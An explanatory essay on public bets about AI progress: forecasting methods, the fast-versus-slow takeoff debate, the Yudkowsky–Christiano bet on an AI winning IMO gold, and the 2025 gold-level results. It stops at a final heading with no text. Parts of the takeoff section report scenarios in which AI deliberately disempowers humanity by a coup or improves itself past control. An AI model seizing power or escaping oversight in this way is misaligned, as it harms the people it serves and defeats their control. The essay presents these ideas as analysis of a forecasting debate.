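# Public bets on AI progress between rival schools of forecasting, and what their results show

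## What do the rival AI forecasters disagree about, and why do they bet?

A public bet on AI progress is a wager, with published terms, on whether AI will pass some test or have some effect on the world by a given date. People who follow the field have made such bets since 2017, mostly for modest sums. The best-known bettors are Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their makers intend. They bet on whether an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students, by 2025, and Christiano conceded.

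The bet grew out of an argument that began in 2008, when Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson on a blog. Scott Alexander recounts the history in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022). Hanson expected AI to change the world over decades, much as industry had. Yudkowsky expected the change to take between a few hours and a few years. Christiano took up the gradualist side in 2018 with an essay called *Takeoff Speeds*, though he still put the chance of a sudden transition at about one in three. Much of the disagreement is about method, because nobody has seen such a transition before and it is unclear what evidence forecasters should use.

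### Three ways to forecast AI

The inside view means forecasting from a causal model of how something works. Yudkowsky gave an example in a text chat with Christiano in September 2021. Suppose someone puts together the parts of general intelligence, and the result gets better with more processors. A hundred times as many processors then give a brain a hundred times as large, and some of its thoughts run ten thousand times as fast. That is more effective brainpower than went into designing it, so it can design a smarter successor. Yudkowsky could argue this without counting past cases or measuring a curve, but every step has to hold, and nobody had observed most of the steps when he wrote.

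Reference-class forecasting starts from how often similar things happened in the past, rather than from the details of the case. The forum entry *Inside vs. outside view* traces this contrast to a 1993 paper by Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo. The economist Bryan Caplan applied the method to AI after ChatGPT got a D on his labor economics midterm. In *AI Bet!*, he estimated that at least 95% of new technologies grossly overpromise and underdeliver, and he bet against AI on that basis, which requires almost no knowledge of neural networks.

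Trend extrapolation means continuing a measured curve. In another chat that month, with Yudkowsky and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI timelines, Christiano did this for the board game Go. Programs had been gaining roughly 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other. He put AlphaZero, a program by the company DeepMind, about 3,200 points above the best system of 2012, which is sixteen years of progress at the old rate in about five years. His first estimate was closer to five years ahead of the trend, but after some corrections he settled on "probably 10 years ahead". The trend in his own example was therefore far off, although he thought programs had beaten the best humans only slightly ahead of schedule.

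Reference classes and trends are both called the outside view, but they often give different answers. A base rate comes from other technologies and doesn't reflect how fast this one is improving, while a trend tracks this technology but doesn't show how often such trends flatten. Suppose a system's exam scores have risen ten points a year for five years. A forecaster who works from the record of overhyped inventions will bet against the next twenty points, while one who works from the trend will expect them in two years. Caplan's exam showed how far apart the answers can be. He reported in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* that, about three months after his bet, GPT-4 had scored 73 out of 100, which would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class.

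A forecast can depend on which reference class or trend the forecaster chooses. Alexander describes the usual argument over classes as "reference class tennis," in which one side says progress will be slow because AI is an economic transition like the Industrial Revolution, and the other says it will be fast because AI is an invention like the atomic bomb. A trend helps only if someone knows what its values mean in practice. Language models up to GPT-3 mostly stayed on an old trend in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word of a text, but the writer Gwern objected that nobody could have told from that curve how low perplexity had to fall before a model became useful.

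The labels "inside view" and "outside view" are rough. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, lists things he had heard people call the outside view, including deference to experts, plain intuition about what is likely, and the feeling that a claim sounds like science fiction. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class. Trend extrapolation is also on the list, but he puts it on his list of inside views when someone argues that the trend is the right one to extrapolate. Cotra's well-known model of AI timelines is on both lists.

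The "outside view" can mean reasoning from base rates or extrapolating past trends, so a sceptic's loss is not necessarily a loss for the outside view as a whole. Caplan reasoned from a base rate. In April 2022, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu offered to bet against rapid progress towards AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can) in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*. Both had conceded by the end of 2023. On the forecasting page *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, Barnett explained that he had not thought carefully about the milestones and had not noticed that past trends pointed to a loss unless progress slowed a lot. Extrapolating those trends would have given him a reason not to offer the bet.

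### Fast and slow takeoff

Takeoff is the transition from AI with modest effects to AI that transforms or ends the human world. A fast or hard takeoff is abrupt, while a slow or soft one spreads over years of visible growth. Yudkowsky's main scenario is an extremely fast takeoff, in which the world economy grows at its usual few percent a year and then everyone dies within seconds.

Christiano expects a slow takeoff, which he defines as world output doubling over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. World output now grows just under 3% a year, which doubles it about every 25 years. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year takes 100%. He therefore expects growth with no precedent in modern history to be visible in economic statistics before output doubles in a single year.

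"Slow" is relative here. Christiano imagines AI that doubles the speed of the whole field of AI research. The next doubling might take six months, the one after that three months, and so on. If the intervals kept halving, all the doublings after the first would fit within a year.

The two men also have similar views of where AI progress will end. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano wrote that AI systems will ultimately be "wildly superhuman", with probably no strong technological hurdle around the human level. He thought there was a good chance that they would deliberately and irreversibly disempower humanity, perhaps in an abrupt coup. He expected the shift from AI having a "large impact on the world" to an unrecognisable world to take years rather than decades, with a real chance that it would take only months. But he rejected the idea that an extraordinarily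 capable system would arrive before weaker ones had already changed a great deal. He argued that before any AI can design molecular machinery, another will do something slightly less impressive, because developers keep training their systems to do impressive things.

Yudkowsky accepts that every invention has precursors, but argues that a precursor with 95% of the technology may have less than 10% of the impact. For example, no cryptocurrency with most of Bitcoin's ideas was carrying a tenth of its transactions a year earlier. His favourite example is that a fairly small change to an ape brain, by evolutionary standards, made both mathematics and spaceships possible, while chimpanzees cannot get even a tenth of the way to the Moon. Christiano answers that evolution was hardly selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so large gains in those abilities were still available. AI companies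 do select for usefulness, he argues, and will make such gains as they become possible. Yudkowsky replies that the human case still proves such a jump is possible, whatever evolution was selecting for.

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree in the same way about AI that improves AI. Christiano said that mediocre self-improvement would come before great self-improvement. Yudkowsky agreed, but thought it would come perhaps a month before. He compared self-improvement to a nuclear pile, where a tiny difference in design can decide whether the reaction dies away or grows. If each splitting atom splits 0.999 others on average, the reaction shrinks by a factor of about 22,000 after ten thousand rounds, and if the average is 1.001, it grows by about as much. Alexander was not convinced by the comparison, since an AI has no obvious counterpart to the neutrons a pile loses, and any system that can keep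 improving itself is already past the threshold in some sense. He thought that predicting a sudden jump required more positive evidence than predicting continued gradual progress.

Smooth progress could still feel sudden, though. Alexander imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 leads only to a minor paper, while its rise from 66 to 200 changes everything, even though the rate of progress is the same in both years.

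The speed of takeoff matters in practice because a slow one gives governments and researchers some warning and weaker systems to practise on. In a fast takeoff, the safety work has to be ready beforehand.

### What a bet adds to the argument

Arguments of this kind can go on for a long time because each side can fit most events into its own story afterwards. A bet sets a deadline for an event and a criterion for deciding whether it happened, and whoever is wrong loses money and some reputation. Agreeing on the criterion can be useful in itself. A reader of Caplan's blog recalled that the economist Greg Mankiw once offered Paul Krugman a bet about the American recovery. Krugman did not respond, and later explained that he had objected to Mankiw's reasoning, never to his conclusion. Negotiating the bet would have made that clear at the start.

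Betting odds express confidence as a number. Suppose Ann stakes $1 against Ben's $4 that some event will happen. She gains $4 if it happens and loses $1 if it doesn't. If the event has probability p, her average gain is 4p − (1 − p), which is zero at p = 1/5, so the bet is fair to both sides at 20%. Ann should want the bet if she thinks the event is more than 20% likely, and Ben should want it if he thinks the event is less likely than that. In general, someone who risks *a* to win *b* is betting at an implied probability of *a*/(*a* + *b*).

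People can expect to profit from a bet they will probably lose, if the odds are good enough. One version of Barnett and Besiroglu's offer paid them $3,000 for every $1,000 they risked if no more than one of seven AI milestones had been reached by 2030, so they would break even if the chance of that was 25%. Someone who thought rapid progress 70% likely could have made the same offer and expected a profit, as commenters complained. The post that had provoked the offer claimed only a better than 30% chance of being in the final run-up to dangerous AI, but anyone taking the other side needed to be 75% sure that at least two milestones would be reached. Barnett pointed out that the milestones fell well short of AGI, and that he and Besiroglu had also offered even odds for 2026, which meant a break-even probability of 50%.

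The economist Alex Tabarrok made the best-known case for betting on beliefs in *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (2012). Nate Silver, whose election model then made Barack Obama a favourite at between 3 and 4 to 1, had offered a critic a bet, and the public editor of the *New York Times* thought this unseemly for a journalist. Tabarrok replied that a forecaster who believes his own odds should accept either side of a modest bet at those odds. If a coin toss chose the side, Silver would have no stake in who won and a strong interest in getting the probability right. The bet is a tax in the sense that a forecaster who exaggerates expects to lose money at the odds he announces, while an honest one expects to break even.

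Winning a single bet proves very little, according to Caplan, who has probably done more public betting than any other economist. He wrote on Econlib (2017) that a single win is like one tennis match, and that someone who loses at 1000 to 1 may only have been foolish about the odds. He thought a long record proved more, and his own then stood at 14 wins out of 14. His readers pointed out that a count of wins leaves out the odds. A bettor who backed only 90% favourites, at fair odds, would win fourteen in a row nearly a quarter of the time without any special insight. Another reader noted that the bets covered many subjects, so the record is weaker evidence of his judgment on any one of them.

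Other economists doubt the value of betting. Tyler Cowen, who had lost a bet to Caplan on unemployment, thought that betting puts the winner in a celebratory mood and lowers the quality of the discussion. In a passage that Hanson quotes in *Suspecting Truth-Hiders*, Cowen adds that science and journalism have long succeeded with hardly any personal bets. Hanson answered that existing institutions tolerate a lot of hypocrisy. Noah Smith objects in *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs* that a bet can be a hedge, or insurance against something the bettor would hate to see. Stephen Hawking's bet against the existence of black holes looks like a hedge, since he spent much of his career studying them. A few hundred dollars is poor insurance for most people, but Smith's caution applies whenever a bettor has other reasons to care about the result.

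Christiano wanted to bet because it would hold forecasters accountable. Yudkowsky kept citing AlphaGo (AlphaZero's predecessor) and GPT-3 as developments that had surprised gradualists, and Christiano answered that anyone who wants credit for predicting such surprises has to say beforehand what he expects. A bet was hard to arrange because Yudkowsky's confident predictions were about what happens once AI is far past human level, and he could not collect on a bet that the world would end. Until then he expected fairly ordinary growth, as Christiano did for the near future, and Alexander remarked that the two worlds "look the same until you are dead". They needed about three more months to find a question on which their probabilities differed and which would be settled while either could still collect.

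## What exactly did Yudkowsky and Christiano bet on?

Yudkowsky and Christiano bet on whether an AI would be able to win a gold medal at any of the four International Mathematical Olympiads from 2022 to 2025. Christiano put the chance below 8% and Yudkowsky put it above 16%, so both thought it probably wouldn't happen. They staked no money. Their wider argument was about the end of the world, and they settled on this question only after a long list of other ideas for a bet had failed.

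### The search for a test

On the night of 14 September 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) first discussed betting on the income of Codex, an OpenAI model that writes computer code. Christiano expected it to climb quickly to some level under $10 million a year and then double every year. Yudkowsky said he might bet on "literally anything else but that". Christiano didn't want those terms, because he was no surer than Yudkowsky that Codex would make money at all. He only thought big jumps were unlikely. Yudkowsky then suggested that a smooth exponential should count for Christiano, a jumpier curve for himself, and stagnation for neither of them, but they didn't know how to measure jumpiness. Income was also a doubtful measure, because programmers might be slow to adopt even a much better tool, and competition could hold a company's earnings far below the value of its product.

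Christiano also predicted that the chip maker Nvidia would do worse than other companies exposed to AI, because he didn't think it could keep selling its chips at what he took to be a tenfold markup. Yudkowsky had no view on this, so the bet would have been against investors in general. He did think people should be impressed if Christiano beat the market.

Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky tried again a week later. Christiano told Yudkowsky to name any quantity or yes-or-no question, and said he would predict by extrapolating trends in every case. Yudkowsky replied that any superforecaster (someone with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments) could do that, and that he could get the same answer by asking one. He said that if Christiano predicted three more years of Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, he would predict the same.

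Yudkowsky offered one weak prediction. He expected AI to take less and less time to get from barely managing a narrow task to beating the best humans at it, as he thought had happened with Go compared with chess. Christiano was keen to bet on this and offered to predict how long AI would take to get from the level of a median high-school student to that of an IMO medallist. Cotra proposed using MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems. But Yudkowsky expected that someone would collect the data and find that the intervals were shrinking, he would say that this was his prediction, and Christiano would say that he had only continued the trend.

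A single benchmark was a poor test of Yudkowsky's view, because he expected some trends to break upward without claiming to know which. He admitted he could not have picked out Go in 2015. He wanted something like insurance on a portfolio of trends, which would pay him when they broke. Christiano said he would bet if Yudkowsky could give him any way to count the breaks. Cotra suggested betting on how many benchmarks in a basket would break from trend within two or three years. Yudkowsky was nervous about the definition of a "break", and he suspected that he and Christiano would both set their odds by looking at how often trends had broken before. He also expected a benchmarked trend to hold for at least one more step, partly because developers aim at the benchmarks.

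Christiano found this frustrating, with some reason, because Yudkowsky had been saying that reality kept surprising people who thought like Christiano. Christiano argued that if the two methods gave the same forecasts for everything before the end, neither could have the better track record. Yudkowsky replied that each of them thought the present world looked just as his own theory predicted, so each kept waiting for the other to make the bold prediction.

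### Working back from the end

In their next conversations, Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky started from the two pictures of the final years and looked for earlier signs of each. Yudkowsky named two that he would treat as strong evidence for Christiano's view: a $10 trillion training run for a single model, and ordinary, fairly good programmers earning $20 million a year. Neither had a date, so only Christiano could win on them. They also didn't match Christiano's beliefs well. When Yudkowsky repeated a similar list in 2022, Christiano replied that he never expected many programmers to earn $10 million, and that he expected people to have faced the danger from misaligned AI before anyone spent $10 trillion on one model.

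A full Turing test, in which a capable judge tries hard to tell the machine from a person, was not a suitable subject for a bet either. Yudkowsky didn't expect an AI to pass one before the end of the world, and Christiano didn't expect it before world output had doubled within a four-year period.

Yudkowsky then raised the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that a machine would prove it before world output was growing at a sustained 7% a year. He guessed that Yudkowsky would say over 90%, which would have been a large disagreement. But Yudkowsky's confidence came mostly from his expectation that such growth would never happen. He gave a proof before the end of the world only about a 40% chance if the end was five years away, and 65% if it was further away. Christiano soon added that a proof wouldn't surprise him much, and they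 dropped the subject.

The most promising idea concerned sudden gains in efficiency. Christiano said that in a few years he would be very surprised if one clever innovation helped more than spending four times as much on computation. Yudkowsky asked whether the transformer, the design behind modern language models, would have counted. Christiano checked the original paper and found that it reduced computation about 100-fold for English–German translation and about 10-fold for English–French. This was more than he had expected, and he accepted it as evidence against his view. He still thought that such leaps would shrink as a field became crowded. He said it would count significantly against his view if DeepMind matched Google Brain's translation results the next year with a tenth of the computation.

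They tested this on an imaginary case set in 2023, in which DeepMind releases a superb translator and a graph showing that it needed a twelfth of the usual training. Even then, the comparison was with a system a year out of date. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone would publish the necessary figures for an expensive model, and Christiano agreed that real cases would almost certainly be harder to judge. They ended the conversation of 24 September without agreeing on terms for a bet.

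All this time they had also been looking for an event that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely and Christiano did not, so that Yudkowsky would be making a risky prediction too. They never found one that would be settled in time. Yudkowsky firmly ruled out some things, such as world output doubling over four years before the end, but Christiano expected those only late in AI's development. Yudkowsky ruled out very little about the next few years. Rob Bensinger, who took part in some of the conversations, described Yudkowsky's view as a fairly flat spread of probability over what might happen, including insane progress in some field out of the blue. Someone with that view will often give 16% to an event that others put at 4%, but seldom the reverse. The bet was therefore likely to be about something surprising that Christiano thought nearly impossible and Yudkowsky thought only improbable.

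### How they arrived at the Olympiad

That event came up in November 2021, in the comments under the published chat. Christiano had mentioned automated theorem proving in passing, as a contrast to the kinds of AI he expected to attract large investments. Yudkowsky replied that he might be more optimistic about it than Christiano, at least as a source of amazing but unprofitable demonstrations, and asked what Christiano thought it would still be unable to do in five years. Christiano named the IMO Grand Challenge, which is to build an AI that can win a gold medal at the Olympiad. He thought that was significantly more than five years away. His median guess was that in five years programs would solve 10% of the problems on the Olympiad's shortlist, excluding geometry and three-variable inequalities, which are easier for machines.

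Yudkowsky said he "would not be surprised at all" by shocking headlines about theorem proving in 2023 and a win at the Olympiad in 2024. He thought the existing algorithms looked a bit weird, as if one key trick was still missing. Christiano put the chance of a win in 2024 at about 1%, then at perhaps 2%, and the chance of one by the end of 2025 at less than 4%. A commenter pointed out that the forecast on Metaculus, a website that pools predictions, was about 8% by 2025, with a median date of 2039. Yudkowsky doubled the Metaculus figure and said "at least 16%".

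Yudkowsky acknowledged that he had not studied the question. Christiano's first numbers also came from memory, as he had last looked closely at Olympiad problems in 2008. He recalled that a bronze medal usually takes three of the six problems and a gold five, and that the difficulty rises steeply. He guessed that easy automation could already solve 5–10% of the problems, and that modest progress plus a fairly serious effort might raise this to 20–40%. Because that could be enough for a bronze, he limited his prediction to gold.

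Christiano then looked at the contests from 2011 to 2020 and found that he had badly underestimated how often four problems were enough for gold. He judged how a very impressive theorem prover would have done on each of the ten exams. Gold looked out of reach in four years, tough but possible in four, and possible in two. In 2020 the machine would have needed five problems, and it would probably have failed on both of the hardest. In 2011 it could have missed two, and brute force looked like it might work on both of the hardest. A developer could also try again every year until an easy exam came up. Christiano wrote that he felt bad about his 4% estimate and deserved to lose some points for it whatever happened.

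Christiano therefore split the prediction. He kept 4% for an AI solving the single hardest problem at one of the four contests, and raised his probability of gold to 8%. This was still a confident forecast against gold, since 8% overall means about 2% per contest if the chances are equal and independent.

Matthew Barnett, who offered his own bet against rapid progress a few months later, thought a lower bar would make a better test. He suggested finding a contest rank that Yudkowsky thought more likely than not and Christiano thought unlikely. Yudkowsky answered that he didn't expect to find anything that he put at 75% and Christiano put at 25% within five years, and that they should start with something less ambitious.

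### The terms of February 2022

In February 2022 OpenAI announced a theorem prover that had solved many problems from American school competitions and two from the IMO. In response, Christiano wrote down the terms of the bet in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* and gave both men a last chance to change their forecasts. The bet was on whether an AI built before the contest could win gold at the 2022, 2023, 2024 or 2025 IMO, under the time controls and other conditions of the Grand Challenge.

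They had already dropped one of those conditions. The Grand Challenge required the developers to release the AI as open source before the first day of the contest. Yudkowsky was willing to predict what the technology could do but not whether a company would release it, and he called the requirement a "foolish little real-world obstacle". Christiano didn't care about it either, and didn't expect anyone to publish a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

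The two predictions still differed slightly. Yudkowsky's original wording required only that the technical capability exist by the end of 2025, shown for example on past Olympiad problems that the AI had not trained on. Christiano's version tied it to a particular year's contest, which takes place in the summer. An AI that first reached the standard in the autumn of 2025 would have satisfied Yudkowsky's wording but not Christiano's. The next section covers the rules that decided the result in 2025.

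The prediction about the hardest problem had a rule of its own. Contestants sit three problems on each of two days, and the last of each day, numbers 3 and 6, are normally the hardest. Christiano's rule was to use problem 6, and to switch to problem 3 in either of these cases:

- problem 6 is a geometry problem;
- problem 3 is combinatorics (roughly, the mathematics of counting and arrangement) and problem 6 is algebra.

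The rule for choosing the hardest problem avoids geometry, which programs handle well, and favors combinatorics over algebra. Christiano would rather have chosen the problem after seeing the exam paper, but thought it better to commit to a procedure. He put the chance of an AI solving that problem at less than 4%. Yudkowsky never gave a probability for this, so the two bet only on a gold medal. A silver or bronze would earn Yudkowsky nothing, because Christiano thought those much more likely, at perhaps 20%.

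The stake was credit as a forecaster. Christiano measured it by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability one person gave the outcome divided by the probability the other gave it. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky's 16% against Christiano's 8% would give a ratio of two, or one bit of evidence. If no AI did, Christiano's 92% against Yudkowsky's 84% would give a ratio of about 1.1, or roughly an eighth of a bit. Yudkowsky stood to gain about eight times as much as Christiano, but on an outcome that both thought unlikely. Christiano also listed the beliefs about AI that he would change if he lost.

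Yudkowsky and Christiano recorded their predictions without betting money. Christiano wanted an answer to the claim that people like him kept being surprised, and a record of who had predicted what was enough for that. He had also said in September that with real money he would have to consider how much a dollar was worth in each possible future, which would have made the odds a less clear measure of his beliefs. If they had bet money at an implied probability of 12%, Yudkowsky would have risked $12 to win $88, and each man would have expected to gain $4 by his own estimate.

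Christiano thought Yudkowsky might want more than one bit for a win, so he invited him, in a post and by email, to announce a higher probability in advance. Yudkowsky would then also lose more if he was wrong. Yudkowsky did not give a higher number, and from then on Christiano treated the prediction as exactly 16%.

### What the critics said in 2022

Most of the objections were about the difference between what is hard for a teenager and what is hard for a machine. Contestants call a problem "bashable" if it can be solved by long mechanical calculation. A geometry problem, for instance, can be turned into a system of polynomial equations, which a computer can solve without geometrical insight.

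One commenter objected to the rule about the hardest problem, arguing that the people who choose the problems have no particular reason to make them hard for machines. For example, Problem 3 in 2005 was an inequality that a program could prove in one line if someone had already written the right routine for sums of squares. The committee might also set a problem close to a theorem already in mathlib, a library of computer-checked proofs. The commenter thought a machine was more likely to solve the hardest problem than to win gold.

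Christiano agreed that this might well be right. He estimated a 2 to 3% chance each year that the hardest slot would hold a three-variable inequality, or about 10% over four contests, and a 50% chance that a serious effort would solve it. Multiplying these gives about 5%, already above the 4% he had given for all routes together. He said that he might ask for a different rule if Yudkowsky wanted to bet on the hardest problem. Otherwise, he would accept the loss of credit, though he would see it more as a technicality and a general forecasting error than as a discovery about AI.

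A second critic thought almost the opposite. He had won a high silver at the 2016 IMO and had recently served on the jury of the Romanian Master of Mathematics, a harder contest that shares some problem selectors with the IMO. He said the IMO jury doesn't worry about a problem being solvable by "bashing", or brute calculation, if that would take a good contestant more than a few hours. Calculations of that length wouldn't stop a program. He thought it extremely likely that a program could already be built to solve most of the geometry, if someone could translate the problems into algebra for it. Two geometry problems would be worth 14 of the paper's 42 points. He also gave better than even odds that machines could solve the easiest combinatorics problems by 2024. The program would then need only one or two of the medium problems in algebra or number theory.

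His example was the 2015 paper. Its five easiest problems were two geometry problems that could be solved by routine calculation, an easy combinatorics problem, an equation to solve in whole numbers and an equation whose unknown is a function. A program made of specialised solvers might have scored 35 points on these without being able to start the sixth problem. He therefore thought an AI was far more likely to win gold than to solve the hardest problem, and that 8% and 4% were too close together.

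Christiano found this plausible and agreed that 2015 would have been a good year for a machine, though he thought that in most years some problems would still be out of its reach. But he accepted the main point about luck. He had felt most confident that the hardest and most unusual problems were very difficult for machines, but he thought solving those problems was much less closely tied to winning gold for machines than for humans. With four attempts, most of his probability of a gold came from the chance of an easy paper. He gave the same answer when another reader asked why he didn't drop the hardest problem and bet on gold alone, since bad luck should average out over a whole paper.

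I think the juror's objection is the more serious of the two because it applies to the event they actually bet on. The terms did not say how general the AI had to be. A collection of solvers built for Olympiad problems could have won the bet for Yudkowsky in a lucky year without providing much evidence about general intelligence.

 

Christiano had first written that anyone who gave him and Yudkowsky equal weight as experts should give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as him if Yudkowsky won. Another commenter thought a factor of about 1.05 was more reasonable, given how little work either man had put into the question. Christiano largely agreed, saying that the bet compared a few hours of his thinking with a few hours of Yudkowsky's, while people really wanted to know whose model of AI was right. He moved the passage to a footnote and added that it would be reasonable not to change one's views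 much, whoever won.

Yudkowsky's side of the bet was also not very unusual. One reader said he would take the same side for different reasons, and another put the chance of a gold at 30%. On Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, a trader reported pushing the price of a similar question down from 58% to 40%, still far above Yudkowsky's estimate. Christiano guessed that most AI academics would be on his own side, but he was uneasy about how the positions lined up. He would have loved Yudkowsky's position to be the more contrarian one and his own to be closer to 50%.

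## Who won the Olympiad bet, and on which terms?

Yudkowsky won the bet. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a language model had scored 35 out of 42 on that year's Olympiad, the minimum for gold, and Christiano accepted that an AI had won gold. After an AI narrowly missed gold in 2024, Christiano had written in some detail how he would judge the 2025 contest.

### The near miss of 2024

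According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), two of the company's specialised systems together earned full marks on four of the six problems from the 2024 Olympiad, for a silver-level score of 28 points. AlphaProof wrote proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and AlphaGeometry 2 handled the geometry. Both unsolved problems were in combinatorics.

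McKay's *Google DeepMind's AI Scores Silver at International Math Olympiad* reports that the cut-off for gold was 29. Google DeepMind scored 28, one point short, but on Christiano's terms it needed another complete solution, because the Grand Challenge gives no credit for partial ones. A machine can therefore score only multiples of seven, and the next score above 28 is 35. Four solutions would have been enough in a year with a cut-off of 28 or lower.

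Time was a bigger obstacle, because contestants have 4.5 hours for each day's three problems, while Google DeepMind's systems solved one problem within minutes and took up to three days on the others. One commenter called this a technicality, since the company could have spread the search over more machines. But it hadn't done so, and the bet was about what an existing AI could do within the contest's limits.

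Readers also asked how much help the systems had received. Experts had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and the Lean version of problem 6 contained the number 2, the answer contestants had to find. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, who had evaluated the solutions for the company, explained that nobody had told the program what to prove. It generated several hundred guesses, ruled out many with simple counterexamples, and then worked on a short list.

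Christiano later wrote that the result matched fairly well his expectation that machines would first solve the easiest problems, geometry, and certain kinds of equations and inequalities. He estimated that solving these would be enough for gold in 10–20% of years.

### How Christiano planned to judge the 2025 contest

The Manifold market on the bet was to resolve to yes if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded, so traders wanted to know what each would accept. Christiano answered at length in the comments on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. He would concede after a "credible public announcement" that an AI built before 15 July 2025 had fully solved enough of the 2025 problems for a gold medal. These were his main conditions:

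- The AI had to finish each day's problems within 4.5 hours.
- Partial solutions earned nothing.
- The AI could write its proofs in any formal language, or in ordinary mathematical prose of the kind contestants write.
- If it wrote prose, it had to settle on one proof per problem, though it could generate many and pick its favourite.
- Nobody could adjust the system after seeing the problems.

He also planned for missing running times. If a company gave times only for the problems its AI solved, he would assume that the system had divided its remaining time equally among the problems it had not yet solved. For example, if an AI solved problem 4 almost at once, it would have 2.25 hours for each of the second day's other two problems, so he would count a solution to one of them that took two hours but not one that took three. If a company disclosed no times, he would ask for them. If he got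 no answer, and the system looked like one that gains a lot from extra computation, he would assume that it had exceeded the time limit.

The condition about adjustments was meant to stop a company from choosing its winner afterwards. An AI counted as built before the contest only if its software was written, its computers existed, and someone had chosen the settings for the attempt. A company could not run a hundred systems for 4.5 hours each, or one system a hundred times, and report whichever run won gold. It could divide its computing power among a hundred approaches, or let an automatic rule choose the most promising one. A hundred separate companies could also each make an attempt with their own computers, and a single success would settle the bet. Christiano would give a company the benefit of the doubt if it made its attempt within a week of the contest and nothing clearly showed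 that it had changed the system after a failure, but a longer delay would make him more suspicious.

He expected companies to do their own marking and would accept their marks if they looked defensible. He didn't want to quarrel over whether a proof deserved six points or seven. If it was seriously unclear whether an AI had earned gold, he would resolve the question to his own probability that it had, assuming a good team leader would argue its case to the jury. He would lean towards pessimism about proofs too long for any human contestant to write.

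For formal proofs, people could translate the problems as long as the translation gave a human reader no meaningful help. If a problem asked for an answer as well as a proof, the AI had to find the answer.

The date caused the most confusion, because Yudkowsky's wording covered technical capability up to the end of 2025, while Christiano's only ran up to the contest. Traders on Manifold argued over whether one of OpenAI's o3 models could settle the bet early with a gold-level score on the 2024 problems, provided it had no prior exposure to them. Christiano replied that he would now judge by the 2025 contest alone, and that he expected Yudkowsky to agree.

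In his longer comment, Christiano also considered looser readings of the bet. He thought an AI allowed to attempt any past Olympiad at any time would have been much more likely to succeed, but that this was obviously not what they had meant. Giving it until the end of 2025 to attempt that year's paper would have raised his probability only from 8% to about 10%. If Yudkowsky claimed victory on an attempt late in 2025, Christiano wouldn't love it but wouldn't think it crazy either, and would conclude that they had been predicting different events. He asked Yudkowsky how he would judge such an attempt, but the question stopped mattering in July.

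### The two gold-level scores

Contestants sat the exam on 15 and 16 July 2025, and OpenAI announced its result on 19 July. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes the announcement by Alexander Wei, a researcher at the company. An experimental model read the official problem statements and wrote its proofs in natural language, in two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or internet access. It solved the first five problems. Wei said that it produced no solution for problem 6 because it "knew" that it didn't have a correct one.

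Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later, for the same five problems. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) describes a version of the Gemini language model that explores several possible solutions at once and can combine them. Unlike the 2024 systems, this version worked directly from the official wording, wrote ordinary proofs and finished within the contest's time limit. The company had given it a collection of high-quality solutions to mathematics problems and some general hints on approaching Olympiad questions.

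Five complete solutions are worth 35 points, exactly the cut-off for gold. Losing a single point would have meant silver, so it matters who marked the proofs. IMO coordinators, who mark the students' work, graded Google's solutions by the same criteria. Three former IMO medallists marked each of OpenAI's proofs independently and then had to agree on the score.

OpenAI had not worked with the IMO on the test. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) quotes Noam Brown, another OpenAI researcher, as saying that the IMO had emailed the company about two months earlier to propose a contest in Lean. OpenAI declined because it was working on reasoning in natural language, and Brown said nobody offered it a natural-language version.

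The official marking of Google's solutions covered only the finished proofs. Gregor Dolinar, the president of the IMO, confirmed the score of 35 and said that the graders had found the solutions clear, precise and mostly easy to follow. But according to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, he also said that the IMO "cannot validate the methods". The organisation couldn't check how much computation the companies had used, whether people had helped, or whether anyone could reproduce the results. *IMO 2025* (2025), a first-hand account of the contest, objects to the phrase "officially graded", arguing that consulting a couple of individual coordinators is very different from marking under a process endorsed by all the contest's officials.

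### Tao's caution

Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, and an IMO gold medalist, warned against comparing such scores with the students'. In a post quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, he described a hypothetical national team whose leader changes the exam conditions. The leader might give the students days instead of hours, rewrite the questions in a more convenient form, or let them use textbooks and computer algebra. The six students might work together on each problem, take hints when stuck, and hand in only their best solution. If no solution was good enough, the leader could withdraw the team without anyone hearing of the attempt.

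Students would still have written every solution, but a team that could not always reach bronze under normal conditions might reliably reach gold under some of these altered conditions. Tao therefore declined to comment on any self-reported result unless the developers had disclosed their method before the contest. He added that he was not writing about any particular result.

His objection matters less for the bet than for the comparison with students. Christiano's rules excluded extra time and any rewording that made a problem easier. They allowed an AI to produce many proofs and choose the best, and they allowed any number of companies to fail in private before one succeeded. They also allowed Google's hints if the company had written them before seeing the exam. Christiano may therefore have been right to concede even if a machine's 35 points are not the same achievement as a student's.

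*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* accepts Tao's points but argues that they matter mainly for comparing AI models. Most high-school students would score zero even with nearly all of those advantages.

### Did the results meet the rules?

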